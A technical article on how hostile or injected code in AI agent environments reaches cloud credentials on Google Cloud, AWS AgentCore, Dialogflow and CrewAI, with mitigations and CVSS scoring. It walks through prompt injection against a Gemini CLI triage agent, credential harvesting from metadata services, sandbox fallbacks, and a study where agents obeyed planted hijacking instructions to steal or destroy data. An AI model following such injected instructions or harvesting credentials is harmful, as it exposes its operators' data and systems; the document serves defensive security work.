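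A reviewer who read only the service agent's role would have overestimated its access. Reading only the viewer's role would have been a worse mistake, because it doesn't mention storage or BigQuery. Google told XM Cyber that both services were working as intended.

### Broad scopes without matching permissions

*Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, examines the same Reasoning Engine account. Unit 42 deployed its own agent with a tool that fetched the account's credentials whenever anyone called the agent. With those credentials, the researchers could read the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. They list the same four storage permissions as XM Cyber, so two teams have confirmed the account's storage access.

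A project owner who deployed such an agent would gain nothing in the project, since an owner can normally read the buckets already. Unit 42 is more worried about ready-made agents that a company gets from someone else. If one contains a hidden tool like this, its author, who had no access before, can read all of the project's storage.

Even a project owner would gain access to some of Google's own resources through these credentials. They opened restricted Google repositories that an ordinary customer account couldn't open. Unit 42 downloaded the container images at the core of Agent Engine from these repositories and found the names of many restricted images that it hadn't known about. The credentials also gave access to storage in the separate project where Google runs the customer's agent. A file there contained the name of another internal bucket, which Unit 42 tried to open but didn't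 have permission to. Google confirmed that the account couldn't alter the production images. Altering them could have affected other customers.

Unlike on the Ray cluster, where narrow scopes restricted a powerful account, the token here had broad scopes and was limited by the account's permissions. The scopes, which customers couldn't edit, covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. By default, the account had no permissions for those services, so the token couldn't open anyone's email. Unit 42 still considers the scopes a weakness because they leave the account's permissions as the only barrier. If an administrator later shared a Drive folder with the account, for instance, hostile code in the agent could probably read it.

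Google has since changed the deployment process, and Unit 42 notes that its original code may no longer work. But the choice of account still matters. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* names the Reasoning Engine service agent as the default and states that the agents a customer deploys share service accounts. An administrator who adds a permission for one agent therefore gives it to every other agent on the same account. Google recommends a separate identity for each agent. Google Cloud's default permissions for that identity cover models and the agent's own logging, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes, but not general access to the project's storage.

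### Four types of AgentCore resource, one credential design

AWS delivers credentials the same way in several AgentCore products. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* examines four types of resource that a customer can create. Each runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine, and can have an execution role. Any code running in the microVM can get that role's credentials.

The table shows how many permissions BeyondTrust lists for getting the credentials from each type. The figures for existing resources exclude any permissions needed to find those resources.

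| Resource | What it runs | Must have a role | Permissions to use an existing one | Permissions to create and use a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The customer's own agent | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Harness | An agent managed by AWS with the customer's settings | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| Code Interpreter | Code that a user or agent submits | No | 2 | 4 |
| Custom Browser | A web browser that software controls | No | 2 | 4 |

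For an existing Runtime or Harness, the one permission needed is `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, which lets its holder run shell commands in the microVM as root. According to AWS's *Execute shell commands in AgentCore Runtime sessions*, the feature is for predictable jobs such as running tests, and the commands run in the same container and environment as the agent. They bypass the agent and its model, so filters on the model have no effect. BeyondTrust sent one command to an existing agent and received the role's credentials in the reply. This works on agents that use AWS permissions to control who may call them, but agents set up to accept login tokens from an identity provider reject the call.

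Some people may have been granted this permission by accident, because any policy that allows all AgentCore actions includes it, as does AWS's ready-made full-access policy. A similar permission allows users to open an interactive shell. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* treats the two as having the same security model, so a company that restricted only the one BeyondTrust tested would still let people in through the shell.

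An attacker who uses an existing resource needs its identifier, which people with read access can look up, and gets only the role the resource already has. Creating a new resource takes more permissions but lets the attacker choose the role. The crucial permission is `iam:PassRole`, the right to hand a role to an AWS service. An engineer who can't use a powerful role directly may still be able to give it to a new code interpreter, run a program there and collect the role's credentials. This works only with roles that AgentCore is allowed to use. BeyondTrust thinks most accidental escalation paths come from companies granting the right to pass roles too broadly. A reviewer who checks only existing agents would miss these paths. For each person who can create AgentCore resources, the reviewer should also list the roles that person can pass.

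Code Interpreter and Custom Browser can run without a role, and the metadata service then has no credentials to return. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* found that AWS's default interpreter includes the AWS command-line tool but no credentials for it.

Custom Browser is the least obvious of the four because it opens web pages and isn't meant to run code that a customer submits. But whoever controls the browser can still send it to the metadata service's address. The service requires an unusual opening request, which would stop an ordinary web page, but BeyondTrust used the browser's automation connection to alter requests after the page made them. Write access to a browser with a powerful role is therefore much the same as access to the role.

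AWS warns of another way in, through a management server that runs on localhost in each Runtime microVM and can provide shell access. If an agent has a tool that can send web requests to any address, an attacker might be able to use prompt injection to reach that server, much as a web page reached the local service in AutoGen Studio. The attacker wouldn't need any AWS permissions. According to AWS, the damage can't spread to other sessions, but this isolation applies only to the microVM itself. An attacker with a shell there can still request the role's credentials, which work on any storage or databases the role can access.

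### Agents that share an environment

In the cases so far, most of what the code could reach came through the service account. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer support chatbots and other conversational agents. The account's token gave very little access there, but the code could still take over other agents.

A Dialogflow developer can add short pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to an agent's conversation. Within a project, all agents that used Code Blocks ran them in the same Google-managed environment. Adding a Code Block required only the `dialogflow.playbooks.update` permission, which a company could grant for a single agent. Anyone with that permission for one agent could therefore run code in an environment that other agents depended on.

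Varonis, a data security company, found that its code could overwrite the file that ran everyone's Code Blocks. The replacement could read each user's conversation history and send it to an outside server. It could also make an agent display any text the attacker chose, such as a request to log in again, and collect the passwords users typed. Even after the attacker restored the original Code Block, the altered file would stay in the shared environment, where the customer couldn't see it.

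The metadata service there supplied a token, but it was for a low-privileged account owned by Google. A reviewer who traced only that account's permissions would have concluded that the code could do very little. The flaw was serious because the code could reach stored data and the other agents' conversations, so a reviewer has to check the contents of the environment as well as the account's permissions.

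Google lets companies set up a security perimeter around their cloud services to stop data from leaving. Varonis had such a perimeter around its agent, but the Code Blocks ran outside it with unrestricted internet access, so they could send data anywhere. When a provider runs code in its own project, the customer has to find out which network restrictions apply there. Google finished fixing the Dialogflow flaws in June 2026, and Varonis knew of no attacks before then.

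An earlier Dialogflow flaw didn't require code. According to Tenable, a user who could edit an agent's tools could set one to contact a Google service with the Dialogflow service agent's identity. When somebody used the agent, the tool would call programs on Google's cloud that the editor had no permission to run. The platform made the request, so the editor didn't have to obtain a token. The same subtraction works here, with the tool's settings in place of the attacker's code.

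AgentCore customers can now choose whether agents share a machine. In the original design, each session has its own microVM, which AWS destroys when the session ends. The alternative runs agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account, and several agents can work on one machine in the same session. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that any code on such a machine can read every agent's credentials. Each agent can therefore use the permissions of all of them. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, hostile code in either can email the records to an outsider, although neither agent's service account allows this alone. AWS advises customers not to run agents that need different permissions in the same session.

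Separate sessions protect users only if users can't enter each other's sessions. AgentCore checks whether a caller may use an agent, but not whether the session ID in the request belongs to that caller. Companies often have one web application that calls the agent for all its users. If that application accepts a session ID from the browser without checking it, a user can supply another person's ID and send requests into that person's session. The application therefore has to keep its own record of which sessions belong to each user.

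### Secrets left in the environment

The last term in the rule is the hardest to determine from a settings page, because developers leave secrets in many places, such as the environment variables in Goel's experiment. Restricting access to a file doesn't always protect the secrets in it. On AgentCore's persistent file systems, AWS stores a file's access permissions but doesn't enforce them within a session, so any code running in that session can read a file that its owner marked as private.

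Agents can also leak secrets through the skills people install on them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on the SkillsMP marketplace on 12 February 2026. It found 520 skills (3.1%) that exposed credentials to someone or something that didn't need them, with 1,708 separate problems among them. Of these skills, 437 exposed credentials because their developers had been careless, and the other 83 were malicious.

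To find them, the researchers searched each skill's code and instructions for signs of credentials, then narrowed the results to 3,156 candidates. They ran these with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in sandboxes containing fake passwords and keys. Each skill ran three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the material it had to read. In these tests, 1,427 skills behaved suspiciously, and three of the researchers reviewed each one to decide whether it had a legitimate reason to send the credential. They judged 907 to be harmless.

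Most of the careless leaks came from debugging. Developers often print values while testing a program, and some forget to remove the print statements before publishing. This used to be a minor lapse on a personal computer, where the text appeared only on the developer's screen. An agent framework captures printed text and passes it to the model, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the password by asking for it. Printed or logged credentials made up 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills (73.5%), or 59% of all 1,708 problems. One skill for Google Workspace printed an access token together with the refresh token used to replace it when it expires, so a thief with both could keep getting new access tokens.

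If an agent's only user owns a credential, printing it gives that person no new privileges. Printing it is dangerous when several people share the agent, when others can read its logs, or when an injected instruction makes the agent send the credential elsewhere. Injection accounted for many of the cases. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked in at least one run with hostile instructions but in no more than one of the three ordinary runs.

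That result is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution. At least some of those skills must have needed hostile text to leak reliably. It would be safer to say that 466 leaked while running, in one condition or the other, and that the remaining 54 had credentials written into their published code.

Credentials were written into the code or other files of 107 skills. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude in the change history. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants are spreading the practice, but they don't report how many of the other skills were written with AI help. If the share is similar, the 72% figure is little evidence for their claim.

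A published credential can still be used after developers delete it from the code, so its owner has to revoke it. The researchers found credentials in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them from the original repositories. Until the owner revokes a credential, the reviewer should count it as part of an attacker's reach, even if the current version of the skill no longer contains it.

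The 3.1% figure comes from one marketplace, and many of the listed skills may have few users. It could also be too low, because the researchers didn't run skills that their keyword search or code analysis had ruled out, and the analysis couldn't follow a secret that a program copied from one variable to another before sending it. They found that 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through a combination of written instructions and code, so a reviewer who searches only the code for passwords could miss these leaks.

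### Reach worked out for two accounts

The table applies the rule to the two Google accounts described above, using results from Shparaga and Hasson and from Unit 42. Its entries are for a caller with only the permissions needed for XM Cyber's attacks. A viewer who could already write to the company's storage would gain less.

| | Custom Code Service Agent, on a Ray cluster | Reasoning Engine service agent, on Agent Engine |
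|---|---|---|
| Policy allows | Reading and writing in storage, BigQuery and logs; getting tokens for service accounts and signing data for them | Reading all the project's storage buckets and chat sessions; using agents' memories; writing logs and metrics |
| Scopes allow | Storage, BigQuery and logs, but no identity operations | The services above, plus Gmail, Calendar and Drive |
| Network can contact | Google's cloud services | Google's cloud services |
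| Stored secrets | None reported | None reported |
| Reach | Reading and writing in storage, BigQuery and logs | Everything in the policy row, but no access to Gmail, Calendar or Drive |
| Caller already had | Permission to list and view clusters | Permission to update an agent |
| Privilege gained | All of the reach | Stored files, past chats and memories across the project, and the right to write logs and metrics |

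## Limiting permissions and isolating the code

A company controls most of the terms in the reach rule, so it can limit what hostile code could do without waiting for a fix. The agent's account is a sensible place to start, because even a very good sandbox doesn't remove permissions the code inside it already holds.

### Attach no account if the code can work without one

BeyondTrust recommends creating AgentCore code interpreters and browsers without a role whenever their work doesn't involve AWS services. An interpreter with no role can still do calculations, draw charts and read any file that someone puts into its session.

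The retailer's agent could compare orders with a forecast in cloud storage without giving the model's program any credentials. The retailer's developers could write ordinary code that looks up which region the analyst covers, downloads that region's forecast and places it in the session with the orders file before the program starts.

This approach takes some development work and reduces flexibility. A program that also needs last year's forecast partway through would have to request the file through a tool, although the tool could then check the analyst's rights each time. The code that downloads the forecast still needs an account, but the model's programs no longer run in the same place as that code. That separation is lost if a developer gives the agent a tool for running commands where the download code runs.

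### Give each agent its own account

If the code needs an account, the next best choice is one made for that agent alone. Google calls this option "bring your own service account". The customer creates an account, grants it only the roles the agent needs and names it when deploying the agent. The agent then runs as that account instead of the default Reasoning Engine service agent, which can read all of the project's storage.

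On AgentCore, the equivalent is a separate execution role for each resource. Developers can easily reuse a role across resources by mistake, because Code Interpreter, Runtime and Gateway (which connects agents to tools) all accept roles that trust the same AWS service. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) points out that a gateway's role may have to read stored secrets, which a code interpreter does not need to do.

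A role's trust policy, which defines who may use the role, can prevent some of this sharing. AWS suggests adding conditions that name the customer's account and, if possible, the exact resource. A role tied to one runtime won't work if somebody attaches it to another. However, AWS's example trust policy for an interpreter with storage access has no such conditions, so a developer who copies it has to add them.

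The main drawback of limiting permissions is the work involved. Someone has to work out what each agent needs, and do it again when the agent gets a new tool. If they leave out a permission, the agent may fail partway through a task. Many developers avoid this work by letting a deployment tool generate the role, but the tool has to grant broad permissions because it has no information about what the agent will do.

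### Cutting down AgentCore's starter role

The AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program for deploying agents, creates an execution role if the developer doesn't supply one. Published descriptions of this role differ. According to BeyondTrust, the role could read every bucket in S3 (AWS's storage service) and had full access to DynamoDB (a database service) and to every secret in Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys.

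Unit 42 found a different set of excessive permissions. The role it examined could read and alter the memories of every agent in the AWS account, run code in any interpreter, start any other agent and download any container image. Combining these permissions made them more dangerous, because an attacker needed an agent's identifier to read its memory. The identifier was hard to guess, but Unit 42 downloaded that agent's image and found the identifier inside.

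AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit's documentation, lists a role that can download any image, call models and write logs, but has no access to S3 files, DynamoDB or secrets. The toolkit may have changed between versions, so a company that has used it should read the policy in its own account instead of relying on any of these descriptions. AWS told Unit 42 that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system". It now directs new projects to a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, but also advises against using that tool's generated policies in production.

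Suppose the retailer attached the role BeyondTrust described to the interpreter that serves its northern analysts. The table shows how to cut it down.

| The starter role allows | The agent needs | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every S3 bucket | One region's forecast, and somewhere to save results | `s3:GetObject` on the northern forecast folder and `s3:PutObject` on the northern results folder |
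| Full access to DynamoDB | Nothing, because the forecasts are files | Removed |
| Full access to all stored secrets | Nothing | Removed |

The new role also lacks permission to list a bucket's contents, so the framework has to give the program the exact file name. This is a minor inconvenience for the developer, but it makes sensitive files harder for an attacker to find. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the researchers found the sensitive files by listing the buckets and their contents.

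An attacker who planted an instruction in the supplier's spreadsheet could still obtain the northern forecast and anything the analyst had uploaded in that session. They could also replace saved results for the northern region with false ones. They could even have the program misreport the comparison to the analyst, which requires no permissions. But they could not reach the other regions' forecasts, the databases or the passwords.

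The attacker would still need a way to send the forecast out. AgentCore's Sandbox network mode, which allowed data to leak through DNS lookups until April 2026, still has to allow connections to S3. A malicious program could include credentials for the attacker's own bucket and try to upload the forecast there. If the retailer runs the interpreter inside its own private network instead, it can limit which buckets the interpreter can contact, but it must set up and maintain the network rules.

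Attackers can also get around isolation by copying credentials. In Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, researchers loaded an interpreter's credentials onto their own computer and could then act as its role. Simple text restrictions on the commands they submitted didn't stop them.

The agent's main process also needs limited permissions. In AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, the sample role for agents deployed as containers can download images from every repository in the account's region. The sample role for agents deployed directly as code lacks this permission. AWS's production example for container agents limits downloads to a single repository, which would have blocked the image download that gave Unit 42 the memory identifier.

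### Restrict who can attach accounts and run commands

A narrow role won't help much if someone can attach a broader one. AWS's ready-made *BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess* policy covers every AgentCore action and lets its holder pass AgentCore any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name. AWS's console and starter toolkit generate roles with such names, so a developer with the policy could use another team's generated role unless that role's trust policy ruled it out.

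The retailer can avoid this by writing its own policy that lists the roles each developer may pass. It will then have to update the list whenever a team creates a role, and developers will sometimes have to wait for an administrator.

BeyondTrust suggests an organisation-wide rule that denies permission to run shell commands inside an agent's environment to all but a few approved roles. On AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere, so the rule would also block people who got the permission through the full-access policy. BeyondTrust's sample rule covers only single commands, and a company that copies it should block the interactive shell too. Engineers who usually open a shell to investigate a fault will have to switch to an approved role first, which could slow them down during an outage.

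### Keep secrets behind a broker

Some agents have to use a secret. For example, the retailer's agent might need a password to log in to the supplier's ordering system. If the developer puts that password in an environment variable, hostile code can read it.

A broker is a separate service that holds the password. The agent sends its request to the broker, which checks the request, adds the password and forwards it to the supplier's system. Code in the execution environment never receives the password, so it can't copy it. But the code can still send the broker any request the agent is allowed to make. A broker that forwards every request leaves the data behind the password unprotected, so it also needs rules about which requests to accept.

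Not every service that stores secrets works this way. AgentCore Identity keeps the keys and tokens that agents use for services such as Slack and GitHub, and AWS recommends it for keeping credentials out of code and logs. But if the agent retrieves a token and makes the request itself, hostile code in the same environment can do the same. AgentCore Gateway is closer to a broker, since it can use stored secrets to call the tool itself. It can also check each call against written rules. AWS warns that all tool calls fail if the gateway's role lacks the permissions needed to evaluate those rules, which is inconvenient but much better than skipping the check.

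When several people share an agent, the service that issues tokens also has to determine whose token to provide. AgentCore can do this using a signed login token, which it verifies, or a plain user identifier, which it doesn't. The sample role for container agents in AWS's documentation allows both methods. Hostile code in an agent with that role could presumably request another user's tokens by supplying that user's identifier. AWS advises companies that have login tokens to explicitly deny the unverified method.

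A broker takes more work than the earlier measures, because the company has to run another service that the agent can't work without. It also puts many secrets in one place, so the company has to protect the broker at least as well as it previously protected the secrets.

### Use short-lived credentials, but limit what they allow

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. An article in InfoQ explains how Google Cloud provides them to programs running elsewhere, through a method called workload identity federation. The customer tells Google Cloud which outside identity providers to trust and under what conditions. A program then presents a token from its own provider, Google Cloud checks it against those conditions, and the program gets an access token that soon expires. The customer has no permanent key to store or replace. Setup requires several components that aren't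 useful individually, and the article's writer at first thought this was a lot of extra work compared with downloading a key.

Google used this method for an agent that sorted bug reports on the public GitHub page of Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent. In Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published in August 2026, researchers showed how an outsider could use the agent to take over a Google Cloud project:

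1. The attacker opened a public bug report that contained instructions for the agent.
2. The agent was supposed to use only permitted tools, but the check on that list didn't work, so the attacker could run commands on the machine handling the report.
3. A file on that machine held cloud credentials in readable form, which let the attacker act as the agent's service account.
4. That account had permission to impersonate other service accounts, through which the attacker could get Editor access to the project.

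The token's expiry time gave little protection here, because an attacker with Editor access needs only a few minutes to copy data or start a machine that keeps running after the token expires. Expiry would have helped more if an attacker had found the credentials in a log a week later.

Google told Pillar Security that the project was a sandbox used only for sorting these reports, so the researchers didn't reach anything more important. But the dangerous permission came from Google's setup script for its official GitHub add-on, which runs Gemini CLI in automated jobs. Other companies that followed Google's instructions could have given their own agents the same permission. The possible damage would depend on what else was in each company's project.

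SecurityWeek reported that Google fixed the tool check on 24 April, in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI. The fix closes one way of running commands, but a company that used the setup script also has to remove the excess permission from its account. An agent that sorts bug reports presumably needs Google Cloud only to call the model. If the account had been limited to that, an outsider using the same attack could have run up the company's bill but not reached its other Google Cloud services.

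Short-lived credentials are more useful if they also carry fewer permissions than the account they come from. AWS notes that a runtime's execution role applies to everything the agent does and can't be narrowed for one request. But an agent can request temporary credentials with a session policy, which removes some of a role's permissions for that session. The retailer's agent could request credentials that can only read the northern forecast and pass them to the interpreter. One role could then serve all five regions without giving any analyst's program access to the other regions' forecasts.

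The interpreter must not have a role of its own in this design, or hostile code can ignore the narrow credentials and get the role's broader ones from the metadata service. The retailer also has to trust the code that chooses the region, since a mistake there would give the analyst the wrong region's forecast. AWS also recommends conditions on where requests can come from, which make copied credentials harder to use.

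### What each type of isolation separates

After limiting the account's permissions, the company can decide how strongly to isolate the code. Isolation methods differ mainly in how they handle the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. Programs send the kernel requests, called system calls, whenever they open a file or use the network.

| Environment | What it separates | What it still shares with the host | Main cost |
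|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Its memory from other programs' memory | The user's files, the network and the kernel | Almost none |
| Container | The files, programs and network settings that the code can see | The kernel | Building and updating images |
| Container with gVisor | The same, and most direct contact with the host's kernel | The kernel, through a much smaller set of system calls | Slower file and network use, and some software doesn't work |
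| MicroVM | A complete small machine with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | More memory and a slower start than a container |

An ordinary process offers very little protection against hostile code. The code can usually read whatever the user who started the process can read, which is why agents that people install on their own computers are so exposed. A container hides the host's files, except for any folders a developer shares with it, but code inside it still sends system calls to the host's kernel, and a flaw in the kernel may let the code escape the container.

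gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts another program between the container and the host. This program handles most system calls itself, so hostile code has fewer chances to reach a flaw in the real kernel. In a microVM, the code can take over the whole operating system and still be inside the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker also needs a flaw in the software that runs it. AgentCore uses Firecracker, the microVM software that also runs AWS's Lambda service, and BeyondTrust says some other companies that host agents provide weaker isolation than this.

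For an agent that runs whatever the model writes, gVisor or a microVM is usually worth using, particularly if several customers share the hardware. The agents themselves can also be a threat. In 2026, some exploited flaws in their operators' systems.

But a microVM doesn't stop code from using an account attached inside it, because the code can get the account's credentials without leaving the microVM. BeyondTrust collected credentials from all four types of AgentCore resource without breaking the isolation.

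AWS advises running an agent's container as a user without administrator rights, which limits how much hostile code can change in the container. This doesn't protect the role's credentials, which any user in the microVM can request.

If the retailer had to choose, it would be better off with an ordinary container that had no account and no network access than with a microVM that had the starter role. An attacker in the microVM could get beyond the session's files just by requesting the role's credentials, whereas an attacker in the container would need a flaw in the kernel or the container software.

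### A sandbox that falls back to a weaker one

A company also has to know that code is actually running in the isolated environment it chose. CrewAI's Code Interpreter tool normally runs Python programs in a Docker container. In CVE-2026-2275, if the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the program in a weaker environment, SandboxPython.

SandboxPython relied on a list of forbidden Python modules. CrewAI acknowledged in a statement that Cullen (2026) published for the CERT Coordination Center that the list omitted `ctypes`, which lets Python programs call C functions. Code that calls C functions can escape Python's restrictions and run on the host. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6 in *CVE-2026-2275* (2026).

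The flaw affects only agents whose developers turned on code execution or added the tool by hand. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-2287, in which CrewAI didn't properly check whether Docker was still running. An agent that started in a container could later end up in the weaker environment, even if the sandbox worked when the developer tested it on the day of deployment.

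CrewAI said it would add `ctypes` and related modules to the list. This fixes the known escape, but the tool would still rely on a denylist. SecurityWeek reported that the maintainers were also working on a better change, making the tool fail closed, so that it refuses to run code when Docker is unavailable. The agent would then stop working whenever Docker does. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a tool that runs code influenced by strangers, and the company at least learns that something is wrong when the agent stops.

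Cullen advises users to monitor whether Docker is available and to prevent the fallback. A company can check whether the fallback has been prevented by stopping Docker in a test system and asking the agent to run a harmless program. If the program runs, the fallback is still there. The same test is useful for any framework that offers more than one sandbox.

### How often agents misuse the permissions they have

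Some researchers have studied controlling each action an agent takes, in addition to limiting its account. This would be unnecessary if models reliably refused to misuse their permissions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a system called GrantBox.

GrantBox connects agents to 122 real tools for managing cloud machines, databases, email and files, inside a container that the researchers can reset after an attack. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 hijacking requests. The ordinary requests need an average of 5.67 tools each. The hijacking requests are meant to make the agent steal or destroy data, disrupt cloud systems, tamper with work or use up resources, and each includes a plausible reason. For every ordinary request, the researchers picked five hijacking requests at random and planted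 them in the material the agent would read. This produced 500 attacks for each of four models in each of two modes.

The attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time on average. The average was 90.55% when agents chose each step as they went, but fell to 79.05% when they wrote a complete plan first, probably because the plan made it easier to notice an instruction that didn't belong. One of the four models, DeepSeek-V3, was slightly more vulnerable with a plan.

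The researchers conclude that more capable models tend to be easier to manipulate because they are better at following complex instructions. Four models are too few to support this, and attacks on the two they mention, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded least often when the models worked from a plan. Newer models may also do better. The experiment tested no defences, so it mainly shows what to expect if a company grants broad permissions and relies on the model to use them properly.

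### Checking each action against a policy

A permission check outside the model doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Progent, for instance, checks an agent's tool calls against written rules, which can also restrict a call's arguments, such as the web address it contacts. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that most systems of this kind check each call separately and so miss attacks that span several steps or agents. Their system, SEAgent, also checks where the information behind a call came from.

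Before the agent runs, someone labels each tool. The labels record what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that action is, whether its output could contain hostile text, and whether the output is personal. While the agent handles a request, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to which others. Whenever the agent tries to call a tool, SEAgent checks the graph against its policies and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

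Once an agent has read unfiltered text from outside, one SEAgent policy blocks it from using any tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another policy stops an agent from sending email after it has read sensitive personal data. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call, so its protection depends on somebody having written the right policy and labelled the tools correctly.

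With these policies, no attack succeeded in either of two standard sets of tests. In one, AgentDojo, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.14% of the time. Ji and colleagues tested attacks through untrusted agents on only one example, in which a web search agent sent another agent a request to unlock the user's front door. SEAgent blocked that attack too.

It's easy to block every attack with strict enough rules, so the results matter only if the agent can still do its work. The researchers measured this on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks. In the version of the test that used SEAgent's memory component, an unprotected agent made 72.97% of tool calls correctly, compared with 68.29% for SEAgent. Ji and colleagues call this a modest difference, but the average hides a much larger loss:

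| Tools needed for the task | Correct without protection | Correct with SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% |

It isn't clear why performance fell so much on tasks with two tools when it improved on longer ones. SEAgent clears the agent's context after each request and has a language model choose which earlier information to restore, so the model may have left out something the agent needed. Policies that blocked legitimate calls are a less likely cause, because in another version of the test, without the memory component, SEAgent blocked no legitimate tasks that needed one or two tools and only two tasks that needed more.

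Both of those mistakes happened when the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would let an attacker do what the policy was written to prevent. It might be better for SEAgent to ask the user in such cases, although people who see many of these questions tend to approve them without reading them.

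The researchers also tested SEAgent on groups of agents that handled travel and mortgage requests. It completed slightly more travel tasks than an unprotected system (74.24% against 71.97%) and clearly more mortgage tasks (63.11% against 52.46%). But they ran this test without labels or policies, so it doesn't measure how much useful work the policies would block. It does suggest the checks are fast, averaging less than a hundredth of a second.

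SEAgent would be hard to apply to the retailer's agent because it treats a Python program as a single tool call. If the developer labels the code interpreter as highly sensitive, the agent can't run any code after reading a supplier's spreadsheet, so it can't do its job. If the developer gives the interpreter a low sensitivity label, SEAgent lets the program run and can't control which files the program opens with the service account. A rule could search the program's text for suspicious words, but that would be another denylist. For agents that write and run their own code, the storage service can better check each action because it handles every file request and applies the account's permissions.

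## Scoring the severity of a flaw

A company can trace an agent's reach to work out what an attacker would gain from its own deployment. A vendor that publishes a flaw has to describe its severity for every customer, and usually does so with a CVSS score. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams worldwide, maintains CVSS. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, but version 3.1, from 2019, is still widely used, and many flaws have a score under both.

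### The base metrics in version 3.1

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines three groups of metrics. The base group covers the flaw itself. The temporal group covers facts that change over time, such as whether attack code is available, and the environmental group covers the circumstances of one organisation. Vendors typically publish only the base score. To get it, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and most of these values have a number attached.

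| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
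| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much data the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

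A security authority is anything, such as an operating system or a sandbox, that controls access to a set of resources. If code in a virtual machine can read the host's files, for example, the scope has changed. Low and high privileges then count as 0.68 and 0.5 instead of the figures in the table.

When rating harm, the analyst counts only the access an attacker gains from the flaw. If the attacker could already read the data and can now also change it, the analyst counts only the harm to integrity. The reach rule likewise excludes what the attacker already had.

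The score combines impact with exploitability, which is how easy the attack is. If the scope is unchanged:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

impact = 6.42 × ISS

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability

If the scope has changed, the exploitability formula stays the same, but the other two become:

impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

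A flaw with no impact scores 0, and no score can exceed 10. The analyst rounds the score up to one decimal place. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

The formula's odd-looking constants are based on a FIRST committee's judgment rather than measurements of damage. The committee sorted real flaws into severity levels, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced that sorting. The committee accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw it considered high could come out as critical. A difference of a few tenths between two flaws' scores is therefore very weak evidence of which is worse.

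### Working out a score of 7.3

CVE-2026-12530 is a flaw in AWS's Python library for AgentCore, in a function that installs extra packages in a code interpreter. Someone who could choose a package's name could craft one that ran commands in the sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) gives the flaw's vector, which is the list of values the analyst chose. The attack vector is network, attack complexity is low, privileges required are low, and user interaction is required. Scope is unchanged, confidentiality and integrity are high, and availability is none. (Published vectors abbreviate these values, so AC:L means low attack complexity.)

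In other words, someone with an ordinary login can attack over a network without any special conditions, provided that another person does something. The attacker can then read and alter important data but can't disrupt the service, and the harm stays under the same security authority. The calculation is:

ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 1) = 0.8064

impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.18

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 2.07

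score = 5.18 + 2.07 = 7.25, rounded up to 7.3

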